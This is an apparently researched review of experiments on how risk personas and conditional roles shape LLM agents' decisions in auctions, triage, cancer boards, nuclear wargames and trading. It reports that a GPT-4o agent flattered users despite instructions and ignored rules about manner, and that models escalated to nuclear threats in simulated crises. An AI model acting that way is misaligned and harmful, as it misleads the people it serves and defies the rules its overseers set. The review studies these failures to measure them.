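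This makes the result for risk aversion hard to interpret, because a seller could have set these prices whether it obeyed the instruction or ignored it. For a trading rule, it suggests that the risk-averse half might change the model's behavior little, and that most of the change could come from the risk-seeking half.

Feng and colleagues also tested models on a task in which a shop orders newspapers before it knows the demand. Without a risk instruction, the models ordered close to the most profitable quantity, so they had room to order less or more. They ordered less when told to be risk-averse and more when told to be risk-seeking. But the risk-averse prompt included the words "prefer to under-order", so the models did not have to work out which action was cautious, whereas an agent with the InvestorBench prompt does.

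### Sealed bids

A second-price auction is a stricter test, because bidders should bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever their attitude to risk. Suppose an item is worth $30 to a bidder who offers $25 to be careful. If the highest rival bid is $20, the bidder pays $20 whether it offered $25 or $30. If the highest rival bid is $27, the bidder loses an item it could have bought for $3 less than its value. Bidding below $30 therefore never saves money, and bidding above $30 can only add wins in which the bidder pays more than the item is worth to it.

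Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, again models from 2024 and early 2025. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn at random between $0 and $49. They measured error as the bid minus the value, so a negative error means the agent bid too little. The average error across the four models was −2.67 without a persona, −4.71 with a risk-averse persona and −1.82 with a risk-neutral one. The risk-seeking persona moved Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from about −0.5 to +8.40, while the other three models' errors changed less.

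The bids differed in the direction the labels suggest, but the risk-averse agents gave up profitable purchases without gaining any safety. They seem to have taken "risk-averse" to mean "offer less". This would be wrong even in an auction where winners pay their own bids, because standard theory predicts that risk-averse bidders there offer more to reduce the chance of losing the item. A trading agent that made the same association would have trouble with a short position, where the cautious order is to buy.

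The average error, ignoring its sign, rose from $3.20 to $4.71 under risk aversion, with increases in all four models. The signed and unsigned averages for risk aversion match, so hardly any of those bids can have been above the item's value.

When the agents were told to seek risk, their bids were off by an average of $3.49, which was not statistically different from before, though their written plans became much more aggressive. The models changed in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error grew to at least $8.40. If the four models contributed equally to the overall average, the other three's average error must have fallen from about $3.60 to less than $1.90. Those three had been bidding too low, and the instruction to seek risk probably moved their bids up towards the correct amount. Their smaller errors therefore don't show whether they understood the role.

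Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose uninstructed bids were off by only 3 cents on average. They report no results for these models with risk personas. A model that can derive the best bid might still make that bid when given a risk persona, since risk attitude has no bearing on the best bid, or the persona might change its bid anyway.

### The degree of an assigned attitude

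These experiments are good at detecting which way an instruction moves a model. To judge whether it moves the model by the right amount, the instruction has to include an amount, and most include only a label. Zhu and colleagues included amounts. They told the risk-averse agents that they would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, and the risk-seeking agents that they would pay $6.

In the utility function above, paying at most $4 for that toss corresponds to an r of about 0.24, and paying $6 to about −0.36. The risk-averse persona is therefore less averse than the average respondent in Sydney, Hong Kong or Dhaka. The auction cannot show whether the models matched this degree of risk aversion, because the best bid is the same for every r. Lotteries could, because an agent with an r of 0.24 values the Sydney gamble at about 8.66, so it should prefer the gamble to a certain 8 but accept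 a certain 9 instead of the gamble. An agent that accepted a certain 4 would be risk-averse, as instructed, but much more so than the persona describes.

Such a test assumes that a utility function describes the agent's choices. Wang and colleagues fitted many kinds of utility function to their models' uninstructed choices between two lotteries. The best one predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A single value of r means little for a model whose choices are so poorly predicted.

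Small differences in wording can also accompany very large differences in behaviour. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gamble as a rich or a poor person. The rich persona started with $10,000 and was given the goal of preserving wealth and avoiding unnecessary risk, while the poor persona started with $50 and was given the goal of taking calculated risks. The poor persona's sessions lasted 34 times as long, though nothing in the prompts specified a difference of that size. Because the personas differed in both money and goal, the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the instruction about risk.

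Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave a newer model a graded persona with six levels of risk attitude. They adapted the levels from the Eckel-Grossman scale, a test in which people pick one gamble from a list ordered by risk. The model played a game in which several companies race to develop AI. In every round, each company chooses Safe, which moves it forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward one and a half. The company in front at the end wins a prize, but the larger its share of Unsafe choices, the more likely it is to lose everything.

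In races of three to five companies, GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025, chose Unsafe in about 25% of decisions when it had no persona. With a persona, the rate was 7% at the two lowest levels of risk tolerance, 38% at the middle two and 58% at the top two. The model's choices therefore varied with the degree of risk tolerance as well as between opposite labels. But no one knows what rate would be correct for each level. The action names could also influence the result, because the model can match a cautious persona to an action called Safe from the wording alone.

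A model can also make sensible-looking choices in this game without weighing the risks. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time but answered only 17% of the questions about expected payoff correctly.

GPT-5-nano's response to being ahead or behind also differed with the persona. Without one, it took more risk when behind, choosing Unsafe in 33% of decisions when last and 20% when leading. At the two most risk-seeking persona levels, the pattern reversed, to 50% when last and 63% when leading. Part of the reversal may arise because choosing Unsafe puts a company in front. If the persona caused some of it, a risk-seeking role would make an agent take more risk when it is winning, in addition to the effect of any rule to do so.

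Pham and colleagues also ran a two-player version without personas on seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared them with human players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People chose it 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. The lottery and reserve-price experiments found that older models were cautious by default, but newer models are not generally so, at least in this game. A risk-averse instruction could reduce Unsafe choices far more in one of these Gemini models than in GPT-5-nano, so a developer who moves an agent from one model to another would have to measure the instruction's effect again.

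## Assigned roles in medical and military decision experiments

Researchers have also given models roles in simulated medical and military decisions. Most of these roles are occupations or temperaments, such as emergency nurse or pacifist. Nearly all the experiments keep the role fixed, so they test only whether a model acts on its assigned role. In one medical experiment, however, the role changes depending on the model's first answer.

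### Triage by emergency doctors and nurses

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models: MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1. The models decided whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. The study compared their answers without a role to their answers when one sentence in the system prompt assigned them a role, such as emergency physician or emergency nurse.

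The two emergency roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke, but often lowered it, by about 10 points, on 201 routine cases.

A general shift towards choosing emergency care could produce both results. Suppose a role makes a model change 20 of every 100 answers from routine to emergency care, without helping it judge any case better. Accuracy would rise by 20 percentage points in a group where everyone needs emergency care, and could fall by as much in a group where no one does. The medical roles made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 points in one model. So at least part of the gain probably came from a lower threshold for sending patients to hospital, rather than from better medical reasoning. Abdullahi and colleagues did not test a family-doctor role, which might have had the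 opposite effect.

The researchers also described the emergency physician as bold or cautious. In the largest HuatuoGPT model, the cautious physician chose emergency care for 72% of patients and the bold one for 69%. In MedGemma the order was reversed, with 85% for the cautious physician and 87% for the bold one. Differences this small could come from the prompt's wording, since the researchers tried only one version of each role. The models may also not have clearly associated caution with either choice. Sending a patient to hospital guards against a missed stroke, but it is also the more drastic step. The same ambiguity arises for a trading agent, since either holding or selling could be the cautious choice.

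Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, one written with a medical role and one without. Although the roles had changed many triage decisions, the clinicians reported low confidence in 96% of their judgments about which answer had the better triage reasoning.

A specialist role can also raise a model's stated confidence. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested two older models and found that the role of expert epileptologist improved epilepsy diagnosis by 13.7% for GPT-4 and 4.5% for Mixtral-8×7B. Stated confidence rose by 9% for GPT-4 and 8% for Mixtral, so Mixtral's confidence grew more than its performance. Persona details that should be irrelevant to the diagnosis may have little effect. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy* found no reliable effect of the physician's gender on the diagnosis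 of two tropical diseases, although with 12 cases per disease it could have missed a small effect.

### Three cancer specialists

Hospitals often decide on cancer treatment in a tumour board, a meeting of specialists from several fields. In *Role prompting modulates linguistic style but not clinical decision structure*, Stifini, Della Penna and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 100 gastrointestinal cancer cases that a real board had already decided. The model recommended a treatment for each case in each of three roles: surgical oncologist, medical oncologist and radiation oncologist. The researchers sorted the recommendations into nine categories, such as surgery, drug treatment and further tests.

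The model's language fitted the assigned specialty in 94% to 99% of answers. Its recommendations agreed with the board's in 84 cases when it was assigned the role of surgeon, 84 as a medical oncologist and 78 as a radiation oncologist. The differences in agreement were not statistically significant.

Stifini and colleagues conclude that the roles lead to similar performance. Their power analysis does not support so firm a conclusion, because 14 of their 15 comparisons between prompting methods had at most a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. Specialists who agree with the board equally often could also be making different decisions, since two of them can each match the board in 84 cases without matching it in the same ones. Agreement among the specialists is a better measure, and all three recommended the same category in 72 cases. Some of the disagreements in the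 other 28 may be random, since each specialist answered each case only once.

The researchers also had GPT-5 write the views of all three specialists in one answer before reaching a joint decision. The three texts then differed much more, and the surgeon prescribed treatments from other specialties in 20% of cases instead of 61%. But agreement with the board was 82%, about the same as before. Here the roles changed the wording far more than the decision, which is not necessarily a failure, since a good surgeon should recommend chemotherapy when the patient needs it.

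### Hurried doctors and a switch to caution

A role can have a larger effect if it includes a priority. Harada (2026), in *Decomposing Persona Prompts for Simulated Clinical Reasoning*, had GPT-5.2 Pro play an emergency doctor who was either hurried or unhurried, and who put either safety or efficiency first. Each of the four resulting doctors assessed 28 invented patients twice, for 224 runs. Four of the cases were designed so that a plan that looked efficient was dangerous. In one, the patient had chest pain that could have come from a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The doctor had to rule out a tear before giving drugs that prevent clots, which help in many heart attacks but can be deadly if the aorta is torn.

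| Doctor's role | Average tests proposed | Dangerous errors in trap cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried, efficiency first | 1.95 | 8 of 8 |
| Unhurried, efficiency first | 3.00 | 0 of 8 |
| Hurried, safety first | 3.38 | 0 of 8 |
| Unhurried, safety first | 4.32 | 0 of 8 |

The roles affected the diagnosis much less than they affected the plan, so a test of diagnostic accuracy alone would have missed most of the danger. The correct diagnosis was among the model's top five in every run, and it came first in 89% of runs even when the model played the hurried, efficient doctor.

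These effects are large, but the prompts partly specified the behavior. The hurried, efficient doctor's role included an instruction to limit testing, and the hurried, safety-first doctor's role included one not to miss contraindications. The eight dangerous errors also come from only four cases, each run twice. Harada wrote the scoring rules and did the subjective scoring alone. Two of the four printed rules for dangerous errors refer only to efficiency-first plans.

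The experiment with a changing role reuses these answers. In *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations* (2026), Harada starts with the hurried, efficient doctor's answer and has ordinary code check the plan. If the code finds a dangerous error, or a plan to send the patient home with vague instructions, it uses the hurried, safety-first doctor's answer instead, so the model never has to read the condition or choose the role.

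The switch reduced dangerous errors from 8 in 56 runs to none, with an average of only 2.14 tests. But the drop to none was guaranteed, because the code switched whenever it found one of the errors Harada counted, and the replacement answers were already known to contain none. The code also used rules written for the individual trap cases, which a hospital would not have for a new patient.

In a second, more informative test, Harada wrote eight pairs of cases in which the second patient was clearly sicker than the first, for example because of low blood pressure, and ran each pair twice. The efficient doctor failed to respond adequately to the deterioration in 10 of 16 comparisons, the safety-first doctor in none, and the switching system in 2. Switching therefore gave most of the protection of permanent caution, though the simulation was small and used stored answers. The first check is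 applied to the efficient doctor's plan, so if that plan overlooks a danger without triggering the code, the safety-first doctor never takes over.

### Pacifists, sociopaths and board-game players

In the best-known military test, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national-security experts with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. They described every player on a simulated team as a strict pacifist in one variation and as an aggressive sociopath in another. The pacifist and sociopath teams' choices did not differ significantly in either of the game's two moves for any of the three models.

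These are old models, and the set-up gave the roles little chance to affect the results. A single model wrote the discussion for a team of six, so it was describing pacifists rather than acting as one. Lamparth and colleagues also report that the simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to.

Unlike the temperaments, orders from the simulated president changed the models' choices. The president's priorities were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Although the prompt included the priority of avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon.

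*Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (Licato, Steinle and Hollis, 2025) uses individual players instead of teams. Its game, PERIL, resembles the board game Risk. Before the game, a model with one of 50 personas gives weights to rules such as "attack if you have more units", and software then picks moves at random according to those weights. In one version, the model sets the weights directly. In the other, it answers a personality questionnaire in character, and a fixed formula turns the answers into weights.

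The questionnaire strengthened the expected link between how strategic a GPT-4o persona sounded and how well it played. The correlation was 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs with the questionnaire, but only 0.08 and 0.05 without it. A persona's apparent taste for risk mostly did not predict success in either version. This does not show that the risk-takers played cautiously, because bold play can win as often as careful play.

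Licato and colleagues infer that a persona prompt alone may not change decisions much, but another of their results suggests otherwise. Players whose weights the model had set directly ranked fairly similarly from one run to the next, with a correlation of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players. Direct prompting apparently did produce stronger and weaker players, but their strength had little to do with the traits in their descriptions.

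### Nuclear crises

In newer wargames, which model is used, what goal it has and which country it advises seem to matter more than how the leader's character is described. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, one of which had a risk-tolerant leadership. The models referred to these roles in their reasoning. For example, before ordering a nuclear demonstration, Gemini wrote that its reputation as "Premier Beta" rested on challenging the established order. Yet when GPT-5.2 played both sides of the same scenario, neither side, including the one with the risk-tolerant role, went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

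Payne never gave the same country a cautious leader, so the games can't measure the effect of the role. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, but in games with one it escalated much further and won 75% of them. But the games with deadlines used different crises, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the difference.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a similar change after they altered a player's goal. Their two simulated countries avoided war over a border dispute, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game ended in nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times.

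*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that an assigned role can change a military decision. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, recommended a course of action in 76 crises, and the experiment varied only which nuclear-armed state the model was advising. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 10% of answers for the United States, 20% for Pakistan and 31% for North Korea. Nearly all of these were threats. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points in any model.

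A country's name gives a model much more information than an adjective does. In a sample of the written answers for China, a quarter mentioned the country's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The differences between countries may therefore reflect real policies, and Jensen and colleagues do not treat them as bias.

Their repeated runs also show that a single run can be unreliable. They asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

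### Which roles changed the decision

The experiments use different measures, so their effects can't be ranked exactly, but the contrast between kinds of role is clear.

| What the role specifies | Comparison | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Emergency doctor or nurse against no role | Accuracy up about 20 points in emergencies, down about 10 in routine cases |
| Specialty | Three cancer specialists | Same treatment category in 72 of 100 cases |
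| Manner | Cautious against bold doctor | 2 to 3 points in two models, in opposite directions |
| Priority | Safety-first against efficient doctor, both hurried | 3.38 tests instead of 1.95 |
| Temperament | Team of pacifists against team of sociopaths | No significant difference |
| Country | North Korea against the United States | 31% nuclear options instead of 10% |

Roles had the largest effects when they told the model what to prioritize or brought in relevant knowledge, while a bare description of character did little. Labels such as "risk-averse" had much larger effects on the investor questionnaires, where some questions were directly about risk. A trading agent deciding whether to buy, sell or hold has no such cue, so its task is more like the cautious doctor's. A developer could replace the label with an explicit priority, such as keeping losses small, and would probably see a larger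 change in the agent's orders. This approach has risks, however. In the role of a hurried, efficient doctor, the model followed its priorities closely and made a dangerous error in every trap case.

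## Tests of conditional instructions

In most of the medical and military experiments, the role stayed fixed. A momentum rule also requires the model to check a condition and pick the matching role. Researchers have tested these two steps with much simpler rules and with the long instructions that developers write for working agents. None of these experiments used a momentum persona, so applying their results to one is partly guesswork.

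### A rule with a one-word answer

In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, have roughly 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the rule, eight worked examples and a new number, and the model supplied the next word. The researchers used the same 250 items in six languages, translating everything except the numerals and the two answer words. Accuracy ranged from 92.6% to 100% across the 18 combinations of model and language.

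A model that answers correctly might first work out whether the condition holds and then look up the word that goes with it, or it might do both at once. The researchers used activation patching to find out which. A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers (34 in Gemma-3-4B), and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, the donor, and save the activation from one layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, the base, and replace the activation at the same layer with the saved one. If the answer changes, that layer carries information that affects the answer.

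A new number normally changes both the condition and the answer, so Thavarasa and Sukumar separated the two with four prompts, some of which swap the words in the rule. The table uses 7 and 3 as examples.

| Prompt | Rule | Number | Condition | Own answer | Base answer after patching, if the layer carries the condition | Base answer after patching, if the layer carries the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
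| Base | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 7 | True | Dog | – | – |
| New number | Above 5 dog, otherwise cat | 3 | False | Cat | Cat | Cat |
| Swapped words | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 7 | True | Cat | Dog | Cat |
| Both changes | Above 5 cat, otherwise dog | 3 | False | Dog | Cat | Dog |

The prompt with both changes has the same answer as the base prompt. If copying an activation from it still changes the answer from "dog" to "cat", the activation must carry the information that the condition is false, and the model then applies the base prompt's rule to get "cat".

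In the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B with English prompts (20 to 22), patching from the prompt with both changes switched the answer in 97% to 100% of cases, while patching from the prompt with swapped words did not change it. At layer 23 the pattern reversed, so from there on the activation carried the answer word. Of the 18 combinations of model and language, 17 met a strict criterion the researchers had set in advance. The other, Qwen3-8B in Tamil, narrowly missed it at the layer their selection rule picked and met it at a nearby one. These models therefore have an internal representation of whether the condition is true, separate from the answer.

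The same was true of other conditions, such as whether a number belongs to a given set or a letter is a vowel, though accuracy was less consistent. Gemma-3-4B got every item right with a threshold of 5, but only 87.5% with a threshold of 3 and 85.4% on the vowel condition.

Thavarasa and Sukumar then looked for a reusable component that chooses the answer once the condition is settled. Through training, they found a direction in the activations that switches the answer between "dog" and "cat". It worked on all the held-out English test items, and on 97% to 100% of items with Tamil or Chinese prompts in Gemma-3-4B. But the same direction switched the answer at most 1.3% of the time for a new pair of words, "fox" and "owl". Training on two pairs at once didn't help with the new pair. They found no general "choose the answer" component, though one could exist in a form that their methods cannot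 detect. The models chose correctly more than nine times in ten, so the absence of such a component would not mean that they choose badly.

The sign of a momentum figure is about as simple a condition as "greater than 5", so a trading agent's model can probably represent it. But the experiment was easier than trading in several ways. The answers were one word long, or at most two in a follow-up, and the eight examples showed the model how to apply the rule, which the InvestorBench prompt does not do for its persona rule. The models tested were also far smaller than the ones companies now use for demanding work, and outside researchers can't patch the activations of closed models. The largest difference is that the experiment's task was complete once the model answered "dog", while a trading agent that has chosen "risk-averse" still has to place an order.

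### Conditions that models notice but do not use

A model can also represent a condition correctly but fail to use it when making a decision. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with unstated requirements. In a well-known example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 100 such scenarios and paired each with a version in which the hidden requirement no longer applied.

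They trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart from a model's activations. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B, so both models' activations encoded the difference. The researchers then patched in activations from a prompt that stated the requirement outright. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the correct answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B has the information but doesn't use it in its decision. But they patched only one layer and one position, so the model may use the information elsewhere.

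The paired versions also showed that seven of the 14 models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, tended to answer as if the requirement applied even when it did not. Ordinary accuracy scores hide this error. Llama-4 was right in 79% of cases with the requirement and 51% without it. An agent with a momentum rule could similarly appear to follow the rule when it does not. If it trades cautiously on every falling day, it may be following the rule or it may be cautious every day, so a test has to include rising days to distinguish the two.

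Extra reasoning made this bias worse. When Li, Krishnan and Padman turned on the "thinking" modes of four models, accuracy on the versions without the requirement fell to 22% or less, apparently because the models inferred requirements that weren't there. Such errors should be rarer with a momentum rule, because it is written in the prompt. In the same experiments, stating the requirement in a sentence raised accuracy by 2 to 29 percentage points more than adding a neutral sentence of the same length.

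Even when a condition is stated, models make errors in both directions. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested professional rules that have documented exceptions. Models ignored an exception that applied (which the paper calls "under-triggering") in 3.5% of the relevant responses, and invoked one that did not apply ("over-triggering") in 1.3%. In *SafePyramid* (2026), where models judged content against a policy in the prompt, over-triggering was a common failure. The models applied an exception because one phrase resembled it, and missed other text that ruled it out. A trading prompt contains many such phrases, like the news item about Tesla's rise over five sessions.

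The order of the two halves may also matter. *Video-IFBench* (2026) gave models that watch videos several conditional branches to choose from, and most favoured the first branch and did worse when the correct one came later. InvestorBench puts the risk-seeking role first, so a model with the same bias would choose that role too often, and an observer could mistake this for a preference for risk.

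### Long instructions and competing ones

Agents in use have to follow long, detailed instructions. In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 707 instructions from 50 agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and had about 12 separate requirements each. Models from 2024 and early 2025 met 46% to 60% of the plainly stated requirements but only 24% to 42% of the conditional ones.

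To find out why four models had failed some conditional requirements, Qi and colleagues deleted the "if" part of those requirements and tested the models again. If a model now succeeded, they counted the original failure as an error in checking the condition. More than 30% of the failures were of this kind. In the rest, the model failed even without the condition. The share of condition errors is probably slightly overstated, because any rewording of a prompt can turn some failures into successes.

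Newer models seem to have less trouble with conditions. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) scored 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 256 rules in 60 multi-turn coding tasks. Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%. The models followed rules of conditional logic 80.9% of the time, slightly more often than the average rule. A condition made a rule much harder to follow in the first benchmark, but apparently no harder in *Harness-IF*. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so their percentages don't measure progress directly.

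Models did have more trouble with rules that conflicted with their default behavior. Huang and colleagues labeled these rules using their own judgment and the results of running tasks without the rules. Every model did worse on the conflicting rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. A model that is cautious by default would therefore find the risk-seeking half of a momentum rule harder to follow.

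The exact percentages in this benchmark are uncertain. GPT-5.2 helped decide about 87% of the verdicts, and when the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, the two models agreed on only 62% of the 116 cases that both could score. The gap for rules that go against the defaults also appeared in the verdicts made by ordinary code alone, so it does not depend on the choice of judge.

Huang and colleagues also studied how an instruction's location affects whether an agent follows it. A coding agent reads rules in its system prompt, a project file, the user's request, and the descriptions of its tools and "skills", which are reusable procedures. In a separate pilot with nine older models, they put incompatible rules in two of these places and recorded which one the agent followed. They then swapped the rules and repeated each test to control for the rules' content.

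| Place of the instruction | Average rank in a conflict (1 is strongest) | How often models followed rules placed there in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 | 73.6% |
| Project file | 2.22 | 79.1% |
| User's request | 2.22 | 54.5% |
| Tool description | 3.78 | 83.1% |
| Skill description | 4.56 | 78.6% |

The two columns of results measure different things. Models followed rules in tool descriptions most often in the main test, but when a rule in one of the first three places contradicted them, models usually followed that rule instead. The percentages also come from different rules in each place. For example, every rule in the user's request went against the models' defaults, which helps explain the low figure there.

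This suggests that a trading agent would often follow a system prompt that calls for steady growth rather than a momentum rule in a skill description. If the rule is in the system prompt and a user asks for bold trades on a falling day, the pilot gives no basis for predicting which the agent will follow. The pilot covered only four conflicts about style in coding work, and only six of the nine models individually showed the full ranking. A developer would therefore do better to remove the contradiction than to rely on the ranking.

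A model can also follow an instruction less reliably when it has other tasks to do. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave three older models rules about the format of their answers, such as writing in capitals, and then added other tasks to the prompt. With five maths problems added, compliance fell from 86–89% to 67–72%. It seemed to fall most for rules about the end of the answer, and it hardly fell for bans on certain words. When the prompt had a prominent heading and a closing reminder, compliance was 90% or higher. That version also left out the writing task that had originally come with the rule, so the heading and reminder may not fully explain the higher compliance. A trading agent usually gives its order after a long discussion of news and earnings, so it also has to keep following its role until the end of the answer.

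### Countable rules and rules about manner

The rules in these benchmarks mostly have a clear standard for success, but instructions about manner often do not, and evidence from an agent in real use suggests that models can disregard them unnoticed. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a randomized trial in which young adults thought through their career plans over four days, either with an agent based on GPT-4o or by answering written questions. The trial ran twice, with a different system prompt each time. The researchers used language models to label all 17,930 conversation turns, after checking the models' labels against those of two human coders.

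They distinguish countable rules, which anyone can check from the text, from dispositional rules, which describe how the agent should behave.

| Instruction | Kind | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Countable | 72% of replies complied |
| Follow the scripted ending | Countable | 98% of sessions complied |
| Ask one question at a time (first prompt only) | Countable | 39% of turns asked for several answers |
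| Collect at least 15 responses (first prompt only) | Countable | 7% of sessions complied |
| Don't automatically validate what the user says | Manner | Praise or reassurance in 51.7% of turns |
| Ask gently challenging questions | Manner | A challenge in 1.2% of turns |

The first prompt did not ask the agent to issue challenges, and the agent issued them in 1.1% of turns. Adding the instruction in the second version made practically no difference, and more than half of the people who used that version never received a challenge.

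Challenges made up 1.2% of the agent's turns. With about 15 agent turns per session, that is about one challenge every five or six sessions. The other turns did not necessarily break the rule, since the prompt also asked for open-ended and clarifying questions and set no frequency. But even one challenge per session would have produced a rate of nearly 7%. The human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, though no plausible definition would make challenges common.

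Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed no rule about manner, but their figures on praise are less clear-cut. The agent praised or reassured people in 84% of turns under the first prompt, which had only a mild warning against too much positive feedback, and in 52% under the second, which was firmer. The two groups of participants also differed, so the wording may not fully explain the drop, but the instruction could have had some effect and still fallen well short of its aim. Two of the countable rules failed badly, which shows that being able to count violations of a rule doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it. Compliance with the length limit also fell within a conversation, from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

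A momentum persona combines a numerical condition with an instruction about how to behave. It is easy to check whether −3% is below zero, but "risk-averse" does not specify a quantity or a particular order to place. It is therefore reasonable to infer, though none of these experiments tested it, that an agent will usually identify the right role but change its trading much less reliably. This may not hold, because GPT-4o is an old model, and challenging the user goes against a habit of agreeableness that training may have strengthened, which has no exact equivalent in trading. The same kind of label also substantially changed answers to investor questionnaires.

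If the inference is right, a developer should replace instructions about manner with numeric limits, for example by allowing at most 20% of the portfolio in the stock when momentum is negative. Nepal and colleagues propose similar rewrites for their own agent, such as at most one affirming clause per reply. To get the agent to challenge users, they suggest giving a second model the sole job of raising one counterpoint per session, and counting how many counterpoints reach the user. They say that failures of the new rules will be noticed, but don't promise that the rules will work better.

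A persona can also interfere with unrelated instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a case in which a model without a persona correctly returned only a regular expression (a short code for matching text), as the prompt required. With an analyst persona, the model added a professional explanation that broke the format. If a trading agent did this, the software that reads its orders might reject them.

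### A test that separates the three steps

An experimenter could find where a momentum persona fails by holding the market record fixed and changing one thing at a time. Wang and Saxena (2026) used a similar design in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* to study how models react to falling prices and fake news. They gave GPT-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same small portfolio under nine five-minute price changes, from −6% to +6%. They also varied the stock, whether a damaging headline appeared, and whether the position had already lost money.

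Even without a persona, the models reacted to price very differently. Without a headline, GPT-5.6-luna never traded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if the position was already losing money, and Gemini 3.5 Flash often bought after a fall if the position was not losing money. A test of the momentum rule therefore needs a control without the rule, to separate the persona's effect from the model's own habits. The test should also use mild news, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time when the headline was about a fraud investigation, which leaves no room for a persona to make a difference.

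The main test would compare orders when momentum is just above and just below zero. For example, on the day when Tesla closed at $222.42, a price of $221.31 three trading days earlier would give momentum of +0.5%, and a price of $223.53 would give −0.5%. The experimenter would change only that earlier price and the momentum figure, then ask for an order. The two prompts would contain almost the same economic information, but the rule would assign opposite roles. A large difference in the orders would therefore be hard to explain by anything except the rule or the sign itself, and the control would measure the effect of the sign.

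The agent should start with part of its money in the stock and choose what share to hold next, from 0% to 100%. A lower share is clearly more cautious, whereas people could disagree about whether "hold" or "sell" is the more cautious order. Suppose the agent with the rule chooses an average of 70% at +0.5% momentum and 40% at −0.5%, and the agent without the rule chooses 60% and 55%. The rule has widened the gap from 5 points to 30, so its effect is 25 points. Raising momentum from +0.5% to +1.5% is another useful check, because the role stays the same and the chosen share should hardly change.

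This test covers the whole chain, so a failure could come from any of the three steps. Two simpler versions narrow it down.

In one test, the experimenter removes the condition and tells the model "you are a risk-averse investor" on some runs and "you are a risk-seeking investor" on others, and assigns no role on the rest. Qi and colleagues used this method. Because the model does not have to read a condition or choose a role, any remaining failure is a failure to act on the role. The runs without a role show how cautious the model is by default.

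In the other version, the experimenter gives the agent the full rule and the full market record but asks only which role applies, not for a trade. If the answer is wrong, the experimenter can ask whether momentum is positive or negative to find out whether the model misread the condition or attached the wrong role to it. A harder check is to swap the two roles, as Thavarasa and Sukumar swapped "dog" and "cat". A model that merely associates rising prices with boldness will get the original rule right and the swapped one wrong. The experimenter should also reverse the order of the two sentences, in case the model favours whichever comes first.

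| Names the right role when asked | Orders change when the prompt states the role | Orders change at zero, beyond the control | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | All three steps work |
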